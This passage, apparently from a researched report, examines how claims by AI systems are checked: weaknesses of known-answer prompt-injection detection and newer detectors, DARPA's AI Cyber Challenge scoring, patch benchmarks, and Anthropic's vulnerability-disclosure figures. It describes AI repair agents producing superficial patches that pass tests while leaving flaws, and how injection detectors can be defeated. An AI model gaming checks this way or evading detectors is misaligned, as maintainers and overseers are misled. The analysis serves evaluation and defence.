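Whoever wrote the untrusted text is unlikely to guess the key, because a key of seven random letters and digits has about 3.5 trillion possible values and the detector can draw a new one for every input. The weakness is that the detection model receives the test instruction, the key and the untrusted text in one context, the stretch of text from which it produces its reply. The model therefore has the key while it processes the untrusted text, however long the key is.

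A cryptographic self-test doesn't need secrecy, because the manufacturer chose the test input and no attacker can write any part of it. A match is therefore good evidence that the code computed the output, even though anyone who takes the module apart can read the correct output stored inside. In known-answer detection, the attacker writes most of the input and can influence the reply that is used as evidence.

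An example from hardware benchmarking shows more clearly what a secret test requires. Suppose a processor multiplies two large matrices *A* and *B* and reports the product *C*. Repeating the multiplication is slow, so a checker can use Freivalds' check, which picks a random vector *x* and compares *Cx* with *A*(*Bx*). This takes far less work. If *C* is wrong by an error matrix *E*, the two results differ by *Ex*. The check is sound only if the checker draws *x* after the processor has committed to *C* and keeps *x* hidden from whoever produced *C*.

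*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) measured the effect of revealing the hidden vector *x*. Against a producer who didn't know *x*, the check limited undetected error to the rounding tolerance, which on one Nvidia processor was 0.1% of the output at 16-bit precision and 0.5% at 8-bit. Once the producer knew *x*, undetected error had no limit because the check misses any error *E* for which *Ex* = 0, and in the paper's example a product corrupted by 50% passed.

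In known-answer detection, the detector draws the key after the attacker has written the text, so the attacker can't know the key while writing. But the detector can't hide the key from the model that produces the reply, because the model needs it to do what the test asks.

### What has followed

The DataSentinel team does not appear to have published a reply to the later study. Four of its five members, with a new co-author, published *PromptLocate* in October 2025, three months after the study first appeared. *PromptLocate* still describes DataSentinel as state of the art and builds on it. Its method tries to find which part of a contaminated text is the injection, so that investigators can trace the injection and recover the rest of the text. It cuts the text into segments and uses a version of DataSentinel, retrained on segments, to identify those with injected instructions. The paper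 calls this detector an "oracle", although it is a classifier that can misjudge whether a segment is contaminated.

The redesigns of 2026 mostly change how the detector reads its answer, and leave the instruction and the untrusted text together. BASIS is a good example. It asks for no secret string. It looks at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes as the model processes it. For each of the model's attention heads (the units that compute these weights), BASIS calculates

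*ρ* = *S*_ins / (*S*_ins + *S*_data + *ε*)

where *S*_ins is the attention on the developer's instructions, *S*_data is the attention on the untrusted text, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether an injection is present. Another estimates whether the model will obey it. BASIS rejects an input only if both estimates are high, and it makes the decision before the model writes anything. An attacker can no longer defeat the test just by getting the right string into a reply, though the attacker's text still affects the attention weights.

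Qin and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting injections on all six models. The second probe is less reliable. In the sentiment-analysis test on Qwen3-8B, BASIS rejected at most 12.4% of the injections that the model would have resisted anyway, while the other detectors rejected 86% or more. The successful attacks it let through never exceeded 3.8% of all attacks, but that total includes the many attacks that would have failed without any defense. Under one template, only 43 of the 500 injections would have worked, and BASIS let through 9 of those 43, about one in five.

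Detectors that read internal signals also differ in what they measure. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compared five of them on two open models. Those trained to recognize that an injection was present generally separated failed attacks from harmless text more strongly, while those based on measures such as diverted attention did better on successful attacks. A developer who wants an application to block only harmful inputs would need a different detector from an investigator who wants to find every attempt.

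Adaptive attacks remain a problem for the newer designs. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) trained a detector on attacks paraphrased by a language model and found that this helped against much stronger attacks that were not in the training data. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the trained detector could keep the success rate of adaptive attacks below 10% with a small loss of usefulness. Without that training, the detector's performance clearly fell under adaptive attack.

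Some defenses don't judge whether text contains an injection. They let the application's model read all incoming text and use ordinary software to enforce rules about which actions the model may take. For example, an email assistant without permission to forward messages can't forward them, even if it follows an injected instruction to do so. Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker can still misuse the permitted actions, and that accurate rules are hard to write when the task keeps changing.

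## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: running the code to settle the claim

Checking whether a program crashes on a given input is easier than checking whether a text contains a prompt injection, because anyone can run the program and see. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a two-year competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, around this kind of check. Teams wrote systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help, and the organizers ran what the systems submitted.

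Seven of the 42 competing teams reached the final, and DARPA announced the results in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the final using the organizers' database and the teams' published code. They include a leading member of the winning team and employees of one of the organizers, so they are not entirely outsiders. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organizers supplied 53 projects and scored 48 of them. The other five came without a harness, a small program that feeds test data into the code under test. The 48 scored projects came from 24 real codebases, such as curl and Wireshark, and the organizers had planted 63 flaws in them, 40 in C code and 23 in Java.

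### Planted flaws and real ones

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. A flaw counts as found if at least one system found it. DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. Its text still says that the systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities identified, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

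The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems patched 12. The counts differ for both C (DARPA's 6 against 10) and Java (12 against 15), and neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues explain why. The totals may differ because one mistake can cause several crashes, so the count depends on how the crashes are grouped.

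The planted flaws served as a known-answer test. The organizers knew how many they had planted, so they could calculate that the seven systems together missed 9 of 63, or 14%. They couldn't do the same for the real flaws because they didn't know how many there were. They wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modeling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't recall the answer from its training data. They also barred the systems from comparing the challenge code with the public version, which would have revealed the planted flaws.

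The miss rate for real flaws could still be quite different from the rate for planted ones. A few of the planted flaws were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", and a patch only had to delete them. Zhang and colleagues also tried ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program mutated inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 flaws without any language model.

### One claim, from submission to verdict

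Suppose a system finds signs that an image library reads past the end of a buffer when a file's header gives a false width. To claim the flaw, it submits an image with such a header and names the harness and the sanitizer to build it with. The organizers' software immediately rejects incomplete submissions. For complete ones, it builds the harness, runs it on the image, and records whether the program crashes. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) requires the crash to be reproducible and to reveal a problem in the project's code, not just in the harness.

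AddressSanitizer, the usual sanitizer for C, surrounds each buffer with forbidden bytes and adds a check before each read or write. When the image library touches a forbidden byte, the program stops and prints the type of error, the line of code, and the chain of function calls that led there. In the final, unlike the semifinal, crashes counted even if no sanitizer had caused them.

For 32 of the 48 projects, the organizers gave the systems a proposed code change and asked them to find flaws that it had introduced or exposed. In these projects, an input scored only if it crashed the changed code but not the original, which served as a control. To recognize when two inputs triggered the same flaw, the organizers compared the crashes and also tested the inputs against their own patches, presumably because two crashes that disappear with the same narrow patch probably have the same cause.

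By the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give, running the 241 counted inputs eliminated 38 that failed to reproduce a crash. Theori, the team that finished third, submitted 21 of them. A developer who received those 38 claims as written reports would have had to investigate each one. The runs also confirmed 22 planted flaws that plain fuzzing had missed and that the systems had found mostly thanks to language models.

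The result of a run still depends on how the tester sets it up. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, crashed the program only on the second execution. The organizers ran inputs 100 times by default, but some systems ran theirs once, got no crash, and discarded inputs that would have scored. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage. AddressSanitizer doesn't check for integer overflows, and only Trail of Bits, which finished second, handled the flaw with the right sanitizer.

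### What a crash leaves open

A reproducible crash proves that a particular input, run through a particular harness, makes a particular build of the program fail, but not that an attacker could use the failure. The harness may call a function directly with data that the full application would reject before it reached that function. The crash may also do little harm, for instance if it only stops a program that restarts itself.

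DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as something that enables a crash reachable through a harness, which determined what the systems could find. The 25 real flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list include stack overflows, memory exhaustion, integer overflows, a memory leak and a Java error about a missing class. None is a missing permission check or a weak encryption key. A system that detected such a flaw could not have scored for it unless the flaw also caused a crash. Flaws in code that no harness reaches were also out of scope.

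Sanitizers can detect more than memory errors. In Java, where ordinary code can't write outside a buffer, they check calls to dangerous functions and stop the program if, say, an input makes it open a file outside the permitted directory. Someone has to write each of these rules in advance. AddressSanitizer also misses some memory errors, such as a write that jumps over the forbidden bytes and lands inside another valid buffer.

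### Thirteen reports with known answers

The final also tested whether the systems could judge other people's claims. The organizers sent out 13 reports in the format used by static-analysis tools, which look for flaws in code without running it. Each report gave a type of flaw and its location, but no input that would trigger it. Eight reports were valid and five were not. A system could answer "correct" or "incorrect", or not answer.

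Three teams relied mainly on finding an input that crashed the program. If the crash matched the report, they answered "correct". Otherwise they usually gave no answer, because failing to find an input doesn't show that none exists. Another three teams asked a language model to read the report and the code and decide whether the report was correct. Theori compared each report with its own list of suspected flaws, answered "incorrect" if nothing matched, and changed the answer if new evidence turned up.

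| Team | Main basis for its answers | Reports answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Working input | 8 | 6 |
| Fuzzing Brain | Working input, then model judge | 7 | 7 |
| Trail of Bits | Working input | 1 | 1 |
| Theori | List of suspected flaws | 7 | 5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Model judge, then working input | 13 | 10 |
| Shellphish | Model judge | 12 or 13 | 9 |
| Lacrosse | Model judge | 0 | 0 |

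Zhang and colleagues put Fuzzing Brain's accuracy at 100% in one place and 87.5% in another. Both can be right, because the rules counted replaced answers as inaccurate, and seven right answers plus one replaced answer give 7 out of 8. The team's score of 6.2 supports this reading. A right answer earned at most one point, so Fuzzing Brain must have had at least seven. By the same reasoning, Theori had at least five.

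The teams that relied on working inputs were right in 14 of 16 answers, but they didn't identify any of the five invalid reports. The two active teams that used models as judges assessed nearly all the reports and were right about three-quarters of the time. Since only eight reports were valid, 42-b3yond-6ug must have recognized at least two invalid ones and Shellphish at least one. A program that always answered "correct" would have been right on 8 of the 13 reports, and 13 reports are too few to show that either judge is more accurate than that program.

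The judges, 42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish, nevertheless earned the most points, with 9.7 and 8.5 against 6.2 for Fuzzing Brain and 6.0 for Team Atlanta, because an unanswered report earned nothing. Reliability also affected the results, since six of the reports arrived in the last two of the competition's seven phases. By then two systems had stopped working, Trail of Bits' after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth.

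Team Atlanta's two mistakes are more informative than the totals. Its system had working inputs and real crashes, but it matched them to reports of flaws that didn't exist. Running the code had shown that there was a flaw, but according to Zhang and colleagues, the team used a language model to decide whether it was the flaw in the report.

### The price of a wrong answer

A team could flood the organizers with guesses if wrong ones cost nothing. DARPA therefore multiplied a team's points on each project by an accuracy multiplier,

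AM = 1 − (1 − *r*)^4

where *r* is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. This ratio resembles precision. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost about 6% of its points, at 40% about 13%, and at 20% about 41%.

The fourth power makes the penalty very mild for a system that is right at least half the time. Suppose a system has five accurate and five inaccurate submissions on a project, worth 20 points before the penalty and 18.75 after it. Another patch would earn 6 points if accepted. Accepting it would raise the system's score by about 6.1 points and rejecting it would lower the score by about 0.5, so the patch is worth submitting if it has more than about an 8% chance of being right. A maintainer who had to read such patches would want a much higher chance of success.

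The penalty was still large enough to change the ranking. It reduced Theori's score by 16.3 points, from 227.0 to 210.7, and Trail of Bits' score by 0.6, from 220.0 to 219.4. Theori dropped from second place, worth $3 million, to third, worth $1.5 million.

Most of Theori's inaccurate submissions were patches. Only 20 of its 63 counted patches were accurate, but the other 43 were not necessarily wrong, because a patch for a flaw that another patch had already fixed also counted as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues trace the low rate to bursts of submissions on one or two projects, probably because the system generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates well enough. A patch that failed the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate, so it hurt a team's score less than a redundant patch did. DARPA reasoned that developers normally find such failures through automated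 testing and then try again.

### How the organizers tested patches

A patch could earn up to 6 points and a triggering input up to 2. DARPA (2025) announced this weighting in March, when it released the first version of the scoring guide. The organizers applied each patch to the original code, rebuilt the program, and ran the available functional tests to check whether it still worked. These included the project's public tests and could include others the organizers wrote. After the deadline, they replayed the triggering inputs.

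In the semifinal, the organizers tested a patch against a single input that triggered the flaw. In the final, they used every input that any team had submitted for the flaw, plus their own, and the patch had to stop all the resulting crashes. A system therefore couldn't pass by blocking only the input it had found. It hadn't seen the other teams' inputs when it wrote the patch, so they worked like the hidden answers in a known-answer test.

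The strength of this test varied from flaw to flaw. In an example from DARPA's guide, a patch for one flaw has to survive five inputs, from three teams and the organizers, while a patch for another has to survive only one, because only one team found that flaw. The inputs for a flaw may also resemble one another, since nearly all the systems used similar fuzzing tools and most drew on language models from the same few companies. Seven teams may therefore have reached a flaw by the same path and left another path untested.

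DARPA explicitly banned tricks that would pass any replay. One was to cure a double free, an error in which a program releases the same piece of memory twice, by deleting every call that releases memory. The program then uses more and more memory until it runs out. The rules also banned patches that edited the harness or the tests, or that moved the faulty code into a separate process where the sanitizer wouldn't detect the crash.

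### Why a patch can stop a crash and leave the flaw

A sanitizer reports where a program did something illegal, which may be far from the mistake that caused it. The following simplified code handles a network packet that states its own length:

```
n = packet.claimed_length
print_name(packet, n)
if packet.log_flag:
    save_name(packet, n)
```

The program never compares a packet's stated length with its real size. Suppose the submitted packet's stated length is far too large, and `print_name` reads past the end of the packet and crashes. A language model reads the crash report and adds a check inside `print_name` that makes it return early if *n* is too large. The submitted packet no longer causes a crash, and the functional tests also pass because the stated length is correct in all their packets.

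An attacker can now set the log flag, and `save_name` will make the same illegal read. The right patch would check *n* once, on the first line, before any function uses it. The bad patch would pass every test in the competition unless one of the other teams' inputs set the flag.

Zhang and colleagues found similar failures when they tested two repair agents on the planted flaws. Some patches stopped an infinite loop by capping the number of iterations, without correcting the condition that should have ended it. Another tried to secure an XML parser but left out one critical setting. A patch to an image library removed the crash but produced wrong colors along the edges of images, which no functional test checked. One systemd patch replaced the original flaw with a memory leak by deleting a call that released memory.

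Such patches are more likely because a typical repair system writes a patch, runs the tests, and tries again until something passes. When a superficial repair is easier than a proper one, it will often be the first to pass. More attempts then produce more accepted patches, but not necessarily more repaired flaws.

### What manual review caught

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent specialized in security patches. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers gave the agents the triggering inputs and the sanitizer reports, and ran each agent three times on every planted flaw. Two people then independently reviewed the patches that built successfully, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests.

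| Agent | Passed automated checks | Failed manual review | Valid after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (37.7%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (45.6%) | 31 |

MultiRetrieval did better than Claude Code on the automated checks, passing them for 90% of the 63 flaws. After people reviewed the patches, MultiRetrieval was slightly behind, and neither agent had repaired much more than half of the flaws. Generating the patches cost about $341 in model fees, and reviewing them took two person-weeks.

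These failure rates apply only to the two agents, not to the 43 flaws that DARPA counted as patched. The competing systems had more elaborate checks of their own, and the organizers tested the systems' patches against other teams' inputs. Zhang and colleagues report that the competing systems correctly patched several flaws for which the agents' patches had failed review, but they still conclude that incorrect patches were common among the finalists.

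The teams with the most accurate patches had generally run extra checks before submitting. They replayed several inputs, asked a language model to criticize the patch, or fuzzed the patched program to look for new crashes. Shellphish fuzzed for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were accurate. By the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule, 11 successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 24%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the perfect record partly to strict filtering and the particular flaws that Shellphish patched, so they don't treat it as evidence that the team had solved the problem.

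### Stricter tests on real vulnerabilities

Two benchmarks from 2025 apply similar checks to publicly reported flaws in real software. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,000 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, and built working test environments for 230. Each environment has a security test, which tries to exploit the flaw, and unit tests for the program's normal functions. The researchers first checked that each security test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the version the developers had repaired.

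The best system was SWE-Agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had one attempt per flaw and was told which function was vulnerable. Its patches stopped the exploit in 61 of the 230 cases, but 8 of those patches broke a unit test, which left 53, or 23.0% of cases. Across all 13 models and agents, 638 patches stopped the exploit, and 81 of those, about 13%, failed the unit tests. The failure rate varied widely between models, from 12 of 53 patches for DeepSeek-V3 to 2 of 42 for OpenAI's o3, so a comparison based only on stopping the exploit would have overstated DeepSeek-V3's performance.

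A dependable test also makes unreliable models more useful. The best system repaired 53 flaws, but at least one of the models or agents could repair 98. Someone with the tests could run all 13 models and agents and keep whichever patch passed, though this would give superficial patches 13 chances to pass instead of one. Wei and colleagues also found language models unreliable at judging whether a patch matched the developers' own. The models often missed syntax errors, which running the code would have exposed immediately, and were misled by superficial similarities.

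In *VulnRepairEval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) required a patch to stop a complete attack. They argue that an input that only triggers a flaw is too weak a test, because a patch may block that input while the flaw remains exploitable. Their software runs the original exploit in two isolated environments that differ only in the patch, and counts the repair if the exploit works without the patch and fails with it. Like any replay test, this one should be used alongside functional tests.

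The best of 12 models repaired 5 of 23 Python vulnerabilities (21.7%), and the average across models was about 7%. With only 23 cases, the best model's true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 44%. Most attempts failed because the model looked in the wrong place in the code. The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can repair.

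Human programmers also write incomplete patches. Wang and colleagues give the example of PyYAML, a widely used Python library for reading configuration files. Its developers patched a vulnerability in 2020, but attackers could still exploit it to run their own code.

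## Anthropic's vulnerability disclosures: finder, reviewer and maintainer

DARPA's organizers could check most submissions by machine because they had built the test environment. When an AI system reports a flaw in software that people use, someone usually has to reproduce it, judge its severity, and persuade the maintainers to fix it. Anthropic uses its Claude language models to look for flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms check the reported flaws, and each project's maintainers decide what to fix. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts for each stage on a dashboard.

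### Two routes to a maintainer

The models include Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations in April 2026 as part of Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it to the public. Each suspected flaw a model reports goes onto a list of candidates. Anthropic sends some of these to six outside firms, with one firm assigned to each flaw. The firm tries to reproduce the flaw and decides whether it is real. If it is, the firm rates its severity as critical, high, medium or low and writes a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

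Sims's *AI Can Find Bugs, But Human Knowledge Still Proves Them* lists what a human reviewer should establish before calling a lead a finding: what the attacker controls, which security boundary the attack crosses, what steps reproduce it, and what harm it does in the configuration people actually run. An outside firm can determine whether the steps work by running the code, but it may know much less about that configuration.

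On the second route, Anthropic sends findings straight to the maintainers without the outside check. It began doing this for maintainers who asked for all the findings at once, and in October 2026 it launched an opt-in service, OSS Scanner, to do the same. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says Anthropic did so because its capacity for human validation had become the bottleneck. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

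The table compares the dashboard's first counts with those of November 2.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
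| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May figures cover Mythos Preview's findings, while the November figures also include those of other Claude models, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure a single model's progress. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the November 2 counts, so Anthropic had probably not published newer ones by then.

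Finding flaws is no longer the slow part. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 by that route. Maintainers already knew about some of the rest, and Anthropic says others went unreported because of a lack of capacity. Maintainers had patched about 12% of everything Anthropic reported, up from 6% in May, and had acknowledged 71%, down from 91%. An acknowledgment means only that a maintainer replied, not necessarily that they agreed with the finding.

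### What a rate of 94.2% covers

The 94.2% rate covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms reviewed, and Anthropic prioritized severe ones. As of May, Mythos Preview had rated 27% of its candidates high or critical, but roughly nine in ten of the reviewed candidates had those ratings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. The rate may therefore apply only to the best candidates.

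The firms haven't reviewed the other 31,590, although Anthropic sent some of those straight to maintainers, who have to check the reports themselves. If half of the 31,590 are real, the overall rate is

(6,009 + 15,795) / 37,966 ≈ 57%

The overall share of real vulnerabilities is 16% if none of the unreviewed candidates are real and 99% if all of them are. Reviewing more of the severe findings would narrow this range only slowly. Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would show what share of them are real to within about five percentage points, and would take about a sixteenth as much reviewing as has already been done.

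Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed how often the model wrongly flagged code as vulnerable. Their essay on Schneier on Security, *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, notes that Anthropic had published only that security contractors agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198, which it calls "impressive, but incomplete". Schneier and Lie wanted the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output, because a tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through the results.

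The dashboard partly addresses this with a false-alarm rate of about 6% on a sample more than thirty times as large, and it includes a definition of what the firms counted. It still doesn't give the rate for unfiltered output, the figure requested in the essay.

"Confirmed" bugs also include real bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic counts them because it relies on the firms for the verdict and learns only later what the maintainers think. The rate measures how often Claude describes a real bug, which is an easier standard to meet than reporting a vulnerability that the maintainers didn't know about and want to fix.

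The confirmation rate rose from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November, but this is weak evidence that the models became more accurate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings by August 26 and confirmed 4,576, which left 432 unconfirmed. By November 2 they had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number unconfirmed had fallen to 367. Newly reviewed findings can't lower that number, so either some of the 432 were still awaiting a verdict in August, or someone later changed verdicts or removed findings from the count. Anthropic doesn't mention the drop in its notes on changes between updates.

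VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions the rate for a different reason. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries among the 7,349 findings on Anthropic's public ledger. It treats the duplicates as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm, since a finding can also be withdrawn when its details are corrected.

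The duplicates still matter to the maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic put the number of unverified reports it had sent directly at nearly 5,000. The November dashboard shows 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. Perhaps a third of the reports sent directly were therefore duplicates or withdrawn. The list of candidates may contain many more unnoticed duplicates.

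None of these figures measure how many flaws Claude misses. Anthropic scans real projects without planted flaws, so it can't calculate a miss rate as DARPA did. In May, a Mythos scan of the data-transfer program curl found one vulnerability that maintainers confirmed, according to Security Affairs' *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, including five that Anthropic's own scanner had just reported. The May scan presumably missed several of the 81, but these numbers don't give a miss rate because some were known before the scan and others may be in newer code.

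### Severity ratings

Severity determines which reports a busy maintainer reads first. The dashboard compares Claude's severity ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings, and the two agree exactly on 88.0%. Agreement is much lower for the 302 findings Claude rated critical. The firms upheld 170 of those ratings (56%) and lowered 110 to high, 8 to medium and 14 to low. Across all categories, Claude rated 169 findings higher than the firms did and 56 lower.

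Even the 88.0% probably overstates Claude's accuracy. The comparison includes only findings on the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic prioritizes severe findings, so one that a firm has downgraded from high to low is less likely to be on the ledger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave figures in May that didn't depend on this selection. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical. In the November comparison, the firms rated 96% of Claude's high and critical findings as high or critical. Claude's ratings may have improved, but a jump that large suggests many downgraded findings are missing from the comparison.

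The maintainers lowered some ratings further. Help Net Security describes 27 published flaws, of which Mythos Preview had rated eight critical. After independent scoring and the maintainers' assessments, one of the eight was still critical. Claude rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage server, as critical, and the outside firm rated it high. The maintainers rated it medium because an attacker would already need the system's most powerful credential and could then only read data. The maintainers of Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running jobs, reduced another critical rating to 2.3 out of 10. That attack also required a privileged credential.

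The code often doesn't show who holds such credentials, so a reviewer who reads the same code as the model can make the same mistake. Only someone who knows how people use the software is likely to correct it.

### How independent each party is

Separation of duties is weaker when one party hires the other. Anthropic engages the six firms, chooses which candidates they see, and publishes the totals. In May it also reviewed a small number of findings itself. But the firms risk their own reputations if they send bad reports, because maintainers will notice. A firm that reproduces a crash also relies more on the program's behavior than on Claude's explanation. The arrangement is weaker for judgments that can't be tested by running the program, such as severity. If the firms see Claude's rating before they choose their own, some of the agreement may come from anchoring, the tendency to stay close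 to the first number one sees.

Maintainers are more independent. They don't work for Anthropic, and false reports waste hours of their time. But their verdicts have their own bias, because rejecting a report saves them the work of fixing the bug, and an overloaded maintainer may reject too many. In May, several told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

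Anthropic doesn't publish how often maintainers reject findings that the firms had confirmed. That figure would test the firms better than the 94.2%, which comes from their own verdicts. VulnCheck suspects that the rate isn't revised to reflect what happens after a finding is reported. Anthropic calls the number of patches a slower but more reliable measure of impact, since a maintainer who writes a patch has put work into the claim. That count isn't fully independent of the finder, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and in May Anthropic was using Claude to search for those patches.

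Deadlines make the division of work more important. Anthropic currently publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, with some exceptions, whether or not there is a patch. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this from January 2027 to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others, on the grounds that when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The new deadlines won't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed. Without that exception, maintainers might have as little as 30 days to do the firms' reviewing as well as their own work.

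Cloudflare, which runs a large network that websites use for speed and protection, acted as finder, reviewer and maintainer at once. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. False alarms were more common in languages such as C, which let a program write to memory directly. The larger problem was that models asked to find bugs tend to report some whether or not there are any. Speculative findings full of words like "potentially" far outnumbered solid ones, and each took time to dismiss. Mythos Preview produced fewer speculative findings than earlier models, partly because it often supplied a working proof.

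Cloudflare therefore separated the duties inside its own software. About fifty agents, each a model working on one narrow task, search for flaws in parallel and can compile and run test code. A different agent, with its own prompt, then rereads the code and tries to disprove each finding. It can't submit findings of its own, so it can only reject a finding or let it stand. Another agent checks whether an attacker's input can reach the flaw from outside the system. Cloudflare considers this the most important step, and maintainers lowered Claude's ratings over the same question.

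Cloudflare reports that the disproving agent removes a meaningful share of the noise, but gives no error rates. Its account is still useful evidence because Cloudflare's own engineers have to deal with any false alarm that gets through. They also found that a few of the model's patches fixed the original bug but broke something else.

### The ledger of hashes

Anthropic can't publish an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, but outsiders can't check a claim that they can't see. The ledger is a partial way around this. For each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it writes a document *d* and publishes only

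*c* = SHA3-512(*d*)

SHA3-512 is a hash function whose output is always 512 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to recover *d* from *c*, so publishing *c* doesn't reveal the flaw. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second document with the same hash either, so publishing *c* commits Anthropic to *d*. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic normally publishes *d*, and anyone can check whether its hash matches *c*.

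The document names the project and the exact version of the code, and gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings known at the time, and a hash of the proof of vulnerability. Anthropic specifies the format down to the order of the fields and the absence of spaces, because one extra space would completely change the document's hash. If Claude rated a flaw critical and the maintainers later call it low, Anthropic can't claim that Claude had also rated it low.

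The hash doesn't prove the commitment date on the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed. A copy posted publicly by an outsider is better evidence. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, posted the first published counts to a security mailing list on May 23, so Anthropic couldn't later revise them unnoticed. Anyone who posts the list of hashes in the same way can show that a particular commitment existed by the day of the post. This could settle who knew of a flaw first when maintainers patch it before Anthropic reports it, as VulnCheck found in September had happened with 18 revealed flaws.

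A hash doesn't show whether the claim behind it is true. Someone could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses, reveal only the correct ones, and appear to have been right every time. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a hash, so outsiders can count the withdrawn entries. But an entry withdrawn before publication shows only its hash and date, so outsiders can't tell what it claimed. The ledger also covers only about a fifth of the candidates.

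### When maintainers are the first check

Before 2026, curl offered money for vulnerability reports. In such a bug bounty, finders send reports directly to the maintainers, with no reviewer in between. A report is worth sending if *pb* is greater than *w*, where *p* is its chance of acceptance, *b* is the payment for an accepted report, and *w* is the money value of the effort of writing it. A language model reduces *w* to almost nothing, so even a report with very little chance of acceptance is worth sending, but the maintainers still have to read it. DARPA deducted points for wrong submissions, whereas a bounty usually just pays nothing for them.

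At the end of January 2026, curl announced the end of its bug bounty. According to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was complaining early in the year about the poor quality of AI-written reports. The project also moved its vulnerability reporting from the HackerOne platform to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) calls that move a mistake and announces a return to HackerOne from March 1, but with "no bug-bounty, no money for vulnerability reports".

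Ending the payments removed one reason to send bad reports, but the maintainers were still the first to check incoming reports. In the summer, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. *The curl summer of Bliss with Daniel and Stefan* (Bressers, 2026) summarizes the maintainers' view that finding a vulnerability now takes far less work, while fixing one takes as much as before.

In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Claude had rated one medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

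| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
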